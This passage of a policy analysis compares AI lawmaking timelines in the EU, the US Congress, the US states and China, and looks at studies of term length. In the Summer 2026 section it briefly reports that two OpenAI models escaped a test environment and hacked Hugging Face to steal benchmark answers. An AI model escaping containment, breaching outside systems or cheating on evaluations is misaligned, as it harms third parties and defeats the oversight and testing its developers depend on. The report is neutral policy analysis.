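The figure represents about 18 people, so it supports the pacing problem less strongly than it seems to. If three of them had chosen "neutral", it would have been 68%. Only one invited expert in seven took part, and those who did may have been more worried than those who didn't. The first round included eight academics, seven people from think tanks and campaign groups, five officials and only two people from industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may have favoured regulation.

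A panel, like the specialists' statements that Marchant collected, shows what informed people believe, not whether the gap is widening. Many of these people have probably read the same literature on the pacing problem. One respondent objected that the idea was an old argument and not universally true, since regulation sets out the values that new technology has to meet.

The answers about remedies are more useful because they draw on what the panel knows about institutions. Asked in the second round what was important for keeping the Act up to date, 84% chose money and staff for enforcement and 78% chose updates through delegated and similar acts. Regulatory sandboxes, which the Commission favours, ranked lowest. Panellists disagreed about whether the Act's approach of sorting uses by risk would last, with 34% thinking it likely and 24% unlikely.

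The panel's concern about enforcement was well founded. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for OpenAI would be about $390 million, based on its 2025 revenue. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot compel anyone, has far more specialists. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and funding of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

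These powers still put the EU ahead of most governments. In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluation of frontier models and for legal permission to coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of this had been European law since August 2025.

Ojanen and colleagues also suggest that elections and parliamentary calendars matter less for AI than for other subjects, because a few private companies hold so much of the power. That may be true of the technology's development, but the AI Act's final negotiations followed the Parliament's calendar almost to the week.

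### The five dates

The rules on uses of AI and the rules on general-purpose models need separate clocks, because they answer different warnings.

| Date | Uses of AI | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | April 2019: the Commission's expert group named scoring, tracking and hidden AI | August 2021: researchers at Stanford published a long report on the risks of foundation models |
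| First formal proposal | April 2021: the Commission's proposal | May 2022: France's text in the Council |
| Adoption | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| First binding duty | February 2025 for the bans; December 2027 for most high-risk systems | August 2025 |
| First major revision | July 2026 | None by July 2026 |

For uses of AI, the response time is five years and ten months if it is measured to when the bans took effect. The bans cover few products that companies were selling, so a stricter measure runs to December 2027 and gives eight years and eight months, provided that legislators do not move that date again. AI in regulated products will take another eight months.

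For general-purpose models, the response time is four years, or five if counted until the Commission could impose fines. The starting date of 2021 is open to dispute. Researchers had warned about losing control of advanced AI long before then, though not about a particular kind of product that legislators could have regulated. Someone who thinks the risks became clear only with ChatGPT would count two years and eight months instead of four years.

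## The US Congress and AI, 2023 to 2026

Most of the companies that the EU's AI Act regulates most strictly are American. Their duties under EU law began in August 2025 and under California law in January 2026, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. Members had introduced dozens of bills, and the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly asking for regulation.

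Two Congresses had the opportunity to legislate on AI in this period. From January 2023 to January 2025, Democrats held the Senate and the presidency, and Republicans held the House. Republicans have controlled all three since then, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Two years of study

In March 2023 Merve Hickok, who leads a think tank on AI policy, told a House committee that the country lacked the laws and the government expertise to manage AI. Two months later OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models.

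Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine private "insight forums" between September and December 2023, where senators heard from company chiefs, researchers and campaigners. Schumer said that when he asked the first group whether government should play a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call the closed-door format a "consequential mistake". The secrecy may have reduced public pressure on senators, but it did not cause much delay, since the forums took less than three months.

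Congressional interest in AI was growing, with the number of AI-related bills rising from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). In May 2024, Schumer's bipartisan working group published its roadmap, which recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, and left the writing of rules to the committees. There was little follow-up, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

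In February 2024 the House appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which published 89 recommendations on 17 December. Two days later Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to make developers guard the most capable models against use in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The bill died when that Congress ended 15 days later. The short time left contributed to its failure, but the House had chosen to start its study more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

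### The 2023 executive order

President Biden moved faster than Congress. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's later threshold, had to report the training and their safety test results to the Commerce Department. The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun to compel these reports. That was 14 months after ChatGPT's release and a year and a half before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

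President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can issue an order without waiting for Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as easily, so the order was secure only until the next election. It was also narrow, requiring companies to report their test results but not to make their models safer.

### The fight over state laws

Pre-emption, when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has since been the hardest AI question in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, so Democrats could not have blocked the ban alone. But many Republican governors and state legislators also objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

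In March 2026, the White House again proposed that Congress displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under its framework, states could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children, but they could not regulate AI development, which the White House regards as inherently interstate.

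On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte, who had co-chaired the task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms:

- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.
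- A licensed private organisation would check each of them twice a year, and violations would cost up to $1 million a day.
- Developers would report serious incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours.
- For three years, states could not enforce laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use them.

Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would help enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the effort in general but objected to the audits. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought Congress should reject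 the draft and pass a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The draft would bar states from amending their rules on AI development for three years, compared with the ten that the Senate rejected. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double ten times in those three years, roughly a thousandfold increase, and states would depend on Congress to act in the meantime. The draft would also end the authority of the federal centre overseeing the system after three years, which might force Congress to revisit the subject, or might leave nobody in charge if it did not.

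### Summer 2026

The administration, meanwhile, was restricting models without a new statute. Days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic then suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The executive branch could evidently act within weeks, but Nolan describes a process with few rules and little transparency, which a developer could hardly plan around.

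In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. "This is a four-alarm fire," said Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

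The bill would set stricter requirements for larger companies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents. Those that also had over $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would need a risk plan and an annual audit. An independent organisation would continuously assess the safety of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. A new official would have 180 days to write the main rules.

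The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time. The developer could challenge the suspension in court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, and it would replace some of the summer's improvised restrictions with a process that companies could predict.

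Like the EU's threshold, this one has the weakness of ignoring computation at the time of use. It is also less flexible, since the new official could raise it but not lower it. A developer that reached dangerous capabilities with less training would not be covered until Congress changed the law.

Trahan's office also narrowed the pre-emption to catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to the office, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft. The bill's summary does not mention the three-year limit, so the narrower pre-emption of state law might last longer.

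### "Pacing the Frontier"

Five days after the bill, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The number of signatories passed 1,200 by the next day. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

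They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They particularly feared AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports three objections to the request. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the companies "could just stop". Others suspected established firms of trying to keep out competitors.

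The objection about China is the most serious, but it applies mainly to slowing down alone. The signatories wanted an international effort partly for that reason, and they accepted that no company or country would slow down by itself. This also weakens Sinofsky's point, although Amodei and the other executives who signed had more power than most to change their companies' pace. Self-interest may well have played a part, but the letter proposed no licence or entry requirement that would obviously hurt newcomers.

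The letter is unusual evidence about planning horizons, because people inside the industry were asking a government to prepare for something that might never happen. The FRONTIER Act would not meet their request, because its emergency orders would apply to a single developer's model, while the signatories wanted to be able to slow all frontier AI development at once.

### September and the recess

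By September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk wanted more government oversight. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. According to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Johnson said companies could slow down without being told to, and America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also described Trump's opposition as an obstacle to consensus.

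Most members were due to leave Washington that week and return after the midterm elections on 3 November. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the recess until the House had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans told House leaders in a letter that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). If so, party leaders could have scheduled votes on those bills.

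John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate that day to pass his bill requiring a "kill switch" that the companies control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill was impossible before the election and probably in the "lame duck" session between the election and January. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that by 28 September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

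NPR's reporter judged that Democrats appeared ready to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. Two days earlier, the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had called for "decisive congressional action immediately". His call was compatible with waiting, because the minority cannot schedule a vote and so risks nothing by demanding one. A bill negotiated in September would also have needed Trump's approval and Republican votes in both chambers.

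### The midterms and the bills left over

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. They flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) put their likely totals at up to 56 senators and 261 representatives.

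Hickok and Rotenberg cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races. Both can be right, because a voter can call something a major factor without switching sides over it, and many voters were probably thinking about data centres and electricity bills rather than catastrophic risk.

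Industry campaign spending seems to have achieved little. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns), lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), summarising a column by the journalist Casey Newton, reports that pro-AI super PACs and Musk got almost nothing for the nearly half a billion dollars they spent.

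The winners then discussed how to proceed. In a letter on 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and that the party had "a two-year audition" before the next presidential election. He suggested a select committee on AI (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, proposed a joint committee of both chambers and independent evaluation of the leading companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer won and announced his team on 3 December.

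A new committee would attract attention, but senators would need time to set up and staff it, and Schumer's forums and roadmap already took up most of a year. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) describes senators debating how to write rules quickly, which suggests they saw the risk of delay. Democrats also gain the power to demand documents and testimony, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations Democrats are planning. These investigations could help close the information gap even if no bill passes.

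Several proposals remained in early December. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers many more.

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Sent to a House committee on 23 July 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Similar duties, as a minimum that states could exceed | Outline published on 19 November, without a bill text |
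| Kennedy's bill | A kill switch that companies control | Kennedy sought a quick vote in September |
| GUARD Act | Limits on AI companions for children | Proposed by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican |
| DEFIANCE Act | Lets victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue | Passed the Senate in January 2026 |

Any bill that does not become law by 3 January will die, including the one to give Congress a new technology office. The SAFE AI Act is the clearest sign of where the debate is moving. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, backs it partly because it leaves room for her state's own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

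Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate. Trump can still veto any bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 29 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate on Hashim's figures. Hashim thinks the midterm defeat might persuade Trump to sign, which is possible but speculative.

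### How unusual is a 4% success rate?

*Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation* (2026), a conference paper, tracked all US AI-related bills introduced from 2017 to 2025. Only 4.23% reached any terminal outcome, which presumably means a final result such as enactment or a veto. The main features associated with stalling were committees that never took a bill up, the difficulty of coordinating several sponsors, and a lack of expertise.

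Few bills on any subject become law. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, members introduced about 19,000 bills and resolutions, and 274 became law, or about 1.4%. In the previous Congress, the rate was about 2%. These figures are not strictly comparable with those for AI bills, because a terminal outcome may be something other than a law, but they give no reason to think that AI bills do worse than others. Members introduce most bills to make a point or start a negotiation, and nobody expects them to pass.

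The percentage has other problems. Bills introduced in 2025 could still pass in 2026. Congress also often adds the text of one bill to another, so a bill that seems to have died may have become law as part of a different one. A national AI research programme, for example, was included in a defence bill that became law at the start of 2021. The obstacles the researchers identified are only correlated with bills failing, and may not be the cause. A committee may ignore a bill because the chair lacks time, or because the bill has no support.

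State legislatures enacted 14 of 191 AI-related bills in 2023, or about 7%, a moderately higher rate than that of Congress. The difference between the states and Congress is much clearer in their timing.

### California, New York and Illinois

| Law | Signed | Duties begin | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
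| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, seven months after its introduction, and signed the milder SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53's duties took effect less than two years after the legislature first took up the subject.

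Shorter political deadlines cannot explain why Congress moved more slowly than these states. Members of the lower house in all three states face voters every two years, as US House members do, and so do New York's state senators. But Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in each state, so they did not have to wait for a better majority.

The states also asked for less, which partly explains their speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest proposals failed and that the ones that passed were more modest and mirrored what companies already did. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are real duties, but the states avoided the most contested ones.

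### Congress in a hurry

Congress can act very quickly. On 20 September 2008, five days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy troubled assets from banks. The House rejected one version on 29 September, and President Bush signed another on 3 October. House elections were a month away. In March 2020, Congress took two weeks to pass pandemic relief.

In both cases the damage was already visible, the president wanted the law, and the law mainly handed out money. A law that imposes duties on an industry usually takes much longer. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, came 22 months after the rescue of AIG. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press that Congress does nothing until it has "a holy heck moment". The Hugging Face hack was a moderately good candidate for such a moment for AI, but few voters had lost anything because of it.

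### What the calendar explains

Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and the Take It Down Act gives a rough idea of the delay this can cause. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but that Congress ended before the House had passed it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and Trump signed it in May. Starting over delayed the law by about five months, even with strong support in both parties and from the White House.

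Waiting for a new Congress in autumn 2026 will probably cause a delay at least as long. But Altman testified more than three and a half years ago, so delays of this size explain only a small part of the total delay. And the calendar mattered in September mainly because the parties disagreed. If they had agreed on a bill, Democrats would have gained nothing by waiting for January.

Support for AI regulation crosses party lines. Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders spoke in favour of restrictions at the same event. Pre-emption divides Republicans, and it was also awkward for Trahan because a campaign group ran advertisements against her position in her own state. Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, such splits can stop a bill that most members would accept in some form.

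The White House's opposition is probably the best explanation for 2025 and 2026. Johnson controlled which bills the House voted on and followed Trump's lead, and a veto threat makes a difficult vote look pointless. White House opposition cannot explain 2023 and 2024, when Biden was asking Congress for legislation. Congress was divided then, and its leaders preferred to study the subject.

Campaign spending is the hardest factor to measure. It would mainly affect members who never sponsor a bill because they fear a well-funded opponent, and those members have no reason to admit it. Hashim thinks the super PACs' failure will make members less afraid. Industry was also on both sides by then. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported outside assessment of their work while the super PACs were spending.

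### The case for waiting, and the reply

One argument against acting early is that existing law applies to AI. Fraud, discrimination and dangerous products are illegal whether or not AI is involved. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Newton points out that after Congress failed to regulate social media, judges and juries did most of the regulating.

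Existing law is less effective when an AI system acts on its own. American hacking law punishes people who intentionally break into computers. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to the police, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it, so it is unclear what a prosecutor could do. Courts also usually act after the harm is done, which makes them poorly suited to dealing with catastrophes.

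The other argument is that waiting lets Congress learn. As a made-up example, suppose a safety law would bring a net benefit of 30 units if AI proves dangerous and a loss of 20 if it does not, and the two are equally likely. Passing the law now is worth 5 on average, half of 30 minus half of 20. If Congress instead waits two years and learns which is true, it can skip the law if AI is not dangerous. If the law would still bring 24 units by then, waiting is worth 12 on average, half of 24.

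The counterargument is that the law may be much less effective later. Companies and customers will have built their operations around AI, suppliers will have borrowed against contracts like Anthropic's that run to 2045, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. If this cut the late law's benefit to 8 units, waiting would be worth only 4, less than acting now. In this example, waiting is better as long as the late law would still deliver more than 10 units.

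The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made an early version of the argument for waiting in 1974. They concluded that uncertainty was a reason to hold off building on unspoilt land, because building could not be undone. The choice for AI therefore depends on whether a bad law or the spread of AI would be harder to reverse. A law that expires after a few years is easier to undo. In the example, if an expiry date cut the harm of a mistaken law from 20 to 5, acting now would be worth 12.5, slightly better than waiting even in the favourable case.

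Evidence is mixed on how entrenched the industry has become. Voters approved more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres in November, and Goldman Sachs warned that moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned American capacity. That suggests governments can still push back. But Newton warns that companies can move data centres to other states or countries, and a data centre is easier to restrict than a model.

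Congress has the most reason to wait on detailed safety standards, which depend on tests that do not yet work reliably. It has the least reason to wait on incident reporting, because the reports would help it learn. If it waits without requiring any reports from AI developers, it may know little more when it finally decides, as happened with derivatives.

### The five dates

| Date | When | What happened |
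|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | August 2021 | Stanford researchers' report on foundation models, the same starting point as for the EU; Altman's testimony to the Senate followed in May 2023 |
| First formal proposal | December 2024 | Romney's bill, which died; the FRONTIER Act followed in July 2026 |
| Adoption | Not yet reached | No federal law on frontier models by early December 2026 |
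| First binding duty | Not yet reached | Biden's order required reports from January 2024 until January 2025, but too narrowly to count |
| First major revision | Not yet reached | |

Hickok's March 2023 testimony does not count as the first warning, because it was about AI in general and did not name the risks these bills address.

Five years and four months have passed since the warning, and three years and seven months since Altman's testimony. The EU took four years from the warning, and California took four years and five months. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act in March 2027 and officials met the 180-day deadline, the main rules would be ready in September 2027, just over six years after the warning. The agencies that wrote the Dodd-Frank rules had deadlines twice as long and missed most of them.

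## Do elections cause the delay? Term-length experiments and China's AI rules

California's legislature has the same two-year electoral cycle as Congress and passed a frontier AI law, but the two legislatures differ in too many other ways for this to settle whether elections cause delay. A better test would randomly give shorter terms to some of the politicians elected to the same chamber on the same day. Argentina and three American states have done that, though only to decide whose seats would come up for election first.

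China offers a rougher test on the scale of a whole country, because no competitive election sets its legislative calendar.

### Argentina's lotteries

When military rule ended in Argentina in December 1983, all 254 members of the Chamber of Deputies took office together. The constitution required half the seats to come up for election every two years, so half the deputies had to serve two years instead of the usual four. Each party's delegation from each province split its members into two equal groups without knowing which would get the longer term. Officials then drew lots in public on 20 January 1984 to decide which group would serve four years.

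*Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011) compared the two groups over the next two years, while the groups worked side by side. It measured floor and committee attendance, work on committee bills, speeches, and the number of bills introduced and passed.

Deputies with longer terms did more on all six measures, though the differences in speeches and bills introduced could be due to chance. They attended 3% more floor sessions and 12% more committee sessions, and passed nearly twice as many bills, according to *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. They scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on an index of all the measures, a small difference by the usual conventions.

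The Argentine Senate held a similar lottery in 2001, when all 71 senators took office at once and drew terms of two, four or six years. Senators who drew four-year or six-year terms introduced 49% more bills than those who drew two-year terms, and scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on an index of three measures.

Campaigning does not seem to explain the gap between short-term and long-term members. Dal Bó and Rossi (2008) tested this explanation in several ways in *Term Length and Political Performance*, an earlier version of the study. If campaigning were the cause, the gap between deputies should have widened in the second year and been larger for those from provinces far from Buenos Aires. Neither pattern appeared consistently. Six-year senators also introduced 81% more bills than four-year senators during their first two years, when neither group had an election coming.

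Dal Bó and Rossi prefer the explanation that deputies work harder when they expect to be in office long enough to see the results. Bills took an average of 327 days to pass after they were introduced, so a deputy with a two-year term who introduced one after about the thirteenth month would probably be out of office before it passed. Only a quarter of the deputies won re-election, so few could count on a second term. Term length also had less effect on deputies near the top of their party's list, whose seats were safer, as expected if this explanation is right.

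This is good evidence for part of the argument about short horizons. A politician who expects to leave soon has less reason to learn a difficult subject.

### Three American states

Arkansas, Texas and Illinois put every state senate seat up for election after redrawing their districts, then assign two-year and four-year terms by lot. Titiunik (2015), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, compared the two groups of senators over their first two years after these lotteries.

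| Senate | Bills introduced, two-year senators | Bills introduced, four-year senators | Votes missed, two-year senators | Votes missed, four-year senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993 and 1995 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Texas, 2003 | 60.1 | 76.9 | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Arkansas, 2003 | 20.6 | 30.7 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Illinois, 2003 to 2004 | 80.0 | 67.6 | 11.1% | 10.7% |

The differences in missed votes in Texas and in bills in Arkansas are statistically significant, and the difference in bills in Texas in 2003 is borderline. The other differences could be due to chance, including the one in Illinois, where two-year senators introduced more bills.

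Texas also allows a before-and-after comparison, because its senators had been at work for more than two months in 1993 when they drew their terms on 25 March. Before the draw, the two groups missed votes at about the same rate. Afterwards, the two-year senators missed many more.

Defenders of short terms say these keep politicians close to their voters. Titiunik compared each senator's voting record with the politics of the district and found no sign of this in any of the three states. Two-year senators in Illinois did raise more money as their election approached, about $239,000 in the final six months compared with $102,000 for the others.

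Illinois is probably the closest of the three to Congress. Its senators meet every year and mostly work full time with larger staffs, whereas Arkansas and Texas hold regular sessions only every other year. Titiunik suggests that full-time legislators may be able to campaign without neglecting their legislative work. If so, short terms may reduce legislative work in Congress less than the Argentine results imply, though the loss of committee staff since the 1980s may have made the reduction larger.

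The evidence from Illinois is weak, though, because officials assigned terms to three large groups of districts rather than to individual senators. All the samples are also small, and Titiunik estimates that they would reliably detect only fairly large effects. *Legislative behaviour absent re-election incentives*, which also uses the Arkansas lottery, studied senators who could not run again because of term limits. It found no detectable effect on five measures of output, but its sample was small too.

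### Effort and foresight

None of these studies measured foresight. The number of bills legislators sponsor shows little about how far ahead they were looking, or even how useful the bills were. One Argentine deputy, Domingo Purita, introduced 123 bills, of which one passed, while another, Jesús Rodríguez, introduced one bill, which passed. A senator with a four-year term might use the time to study the risks of a new technology or to sponsor more bills about road names. Researchers could use the same lotteries to test foresight if they sorted the bills by how soon the benefits would arrive.

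The lotteries also only compared members of the same chamber. Time for debate and voting is limited, so the extra laws that deputies with longer terms passed may have displaced other members' bills. Titiunik warns that lengthening everyone's term could change how members deal with each other, with effects that can't be predicted from the lotteries. A chamber of hard-working members can also deadlock, as Congress often has over pre-emption.

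### Law-making before elections

Other researchers count laws over time. A "political legislation cycle" is a regular rise and fall in law-making that follows the electoral calendar. *Political legislation cycles* (Padovano, 2025) summarises the theory that legislators pass laws that please voters shortly before an election and laws that satisfy lobbies at the start of a term.

A fair amount of evidence supports such cycles. Padovano and Gavoille (2017), in *Legislative cycles in a semipresidential system*, examined French legislation month by month from 1959 to 2012 and found cycles linked to both presidential and parliamentary elections. The pattern is less sharp in South Korea, where Lagona and Padovano (2021), in *How does legislative behavior change when the country becomes democratic?*, found more of an upward trend than a peak before the vote. Youssoufa Sy found in a doctoral thesis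 that laws providing public goods peaked before elections, while those serving private interests followed weaker cycles.

So elections can hurry legislators as well as distract them, and the EU's rush to finish the AI Act before the 2024 European election fits the pattern. Bunching laws before a vote can still delay them, because some could have passed earlier. Suppose a parliament with a five-year term would normally pass 100 laws a year, but instead passes 80 in each of the first four years and 180 in the last. The total is the same, but the average law arrives about five months later. That is about as long as the delay to the Take It Down Act, but short compared with the years that most of the laws in these cases took.

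The theory also fit events in Washington poorly in autumn 2026. Congress recessed without passing an AI safety law, even though the law would have been a popular public good and an election was weeks away.

In Italy, ministers tend to issue decrees early in a parliament's term, while parliament tends to pass laws towards the end. The electoral calendar therefore affects the two kinds of rule differently even within one country, so any comparison with China has to take the kind of rule into account.

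### Agency measures and statutes in China

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), serves five-year terms, but lower-level congresses choose its deputies from candidates acceptable to the Communist Party. Neither the deputies nor the country's leaders risk losing office in a competitive election.

A Chinese statute needs the approval of the National People's Congress, which normally meets once a year, or of its Standing Committee, which meets roughly every two months and usually reads a bill two or three times. Regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below statutes, and rules from individual ministries and agencies, often called "measures" or "provisions", rank below those regulations. An agency can write measures in a few months. But it can impose new duties only if a higher-level law or regulation gives it a basis, and it can't normally set a fine above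 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) on its own authority.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led work on the three main AI rules, all of which are agency documents.

The regulator published draft provisions on synthetic media in January 2022, issued the final text that November and put it into force in January 2023. Providers had to verify users' identities and label AI-generated content that might mislead people.

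**Generative AI.** On 11 April 2023, just over four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the regulator published draft measures for services that generate text, images and other content. It approved a revised version in May and published it with six other agencies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Companies must use lawfully obtained training data and keep banned content out of their systems' output. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

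China published draft rules on labelling AI-generated material in September 2024 and final rules in March 2025, which took effect that September. Services must put visible labels on the material and hidden ones in the file data, and platforms must check for them.

*“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) cites the synthetic media provisions as an example of rapid obsolescence, because ChatGPT appeared five days after the regulator issued them. This seems too harsh, since the provisions already covered programs that hold conversations or write text, and the 2023 measures relied on them for labelling. The regulator had described what the technology did, and that description still applied when a much better product came out.

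### The AI law that left the plan

China has been much slower with a general AI statute. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) reports that the State Council announced, a few months after ChatGPT's release, that it would work towards one. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee. The 2025 plan left it out and contained only a commitment to advance legislation on the "healthy development" of AI.

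Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) describes proposals by Quan Heng and other deputies for a comprehensive law, which a leading legal newspaper put on its front page that June.

The 2026 plans do not restore the bill. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the legislature's plan, lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review, none of them a general AI law. AI appears only among the subjects for research and drafting, which the legislature will review if circumstances allow. The cabinet's plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), says that comprehensive AI legislation "will be accelerated" but includes no AI law among its 14 draft laws and 24 regulations.

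These lists give some indication of which laws will pass soon. ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026) found that only four of the 16 draft laws in the 2025 plan were still pending a year later. The government also passes some rules it never listed, so an AI law could still come soon, but its absence from the lists makes that unlikely.

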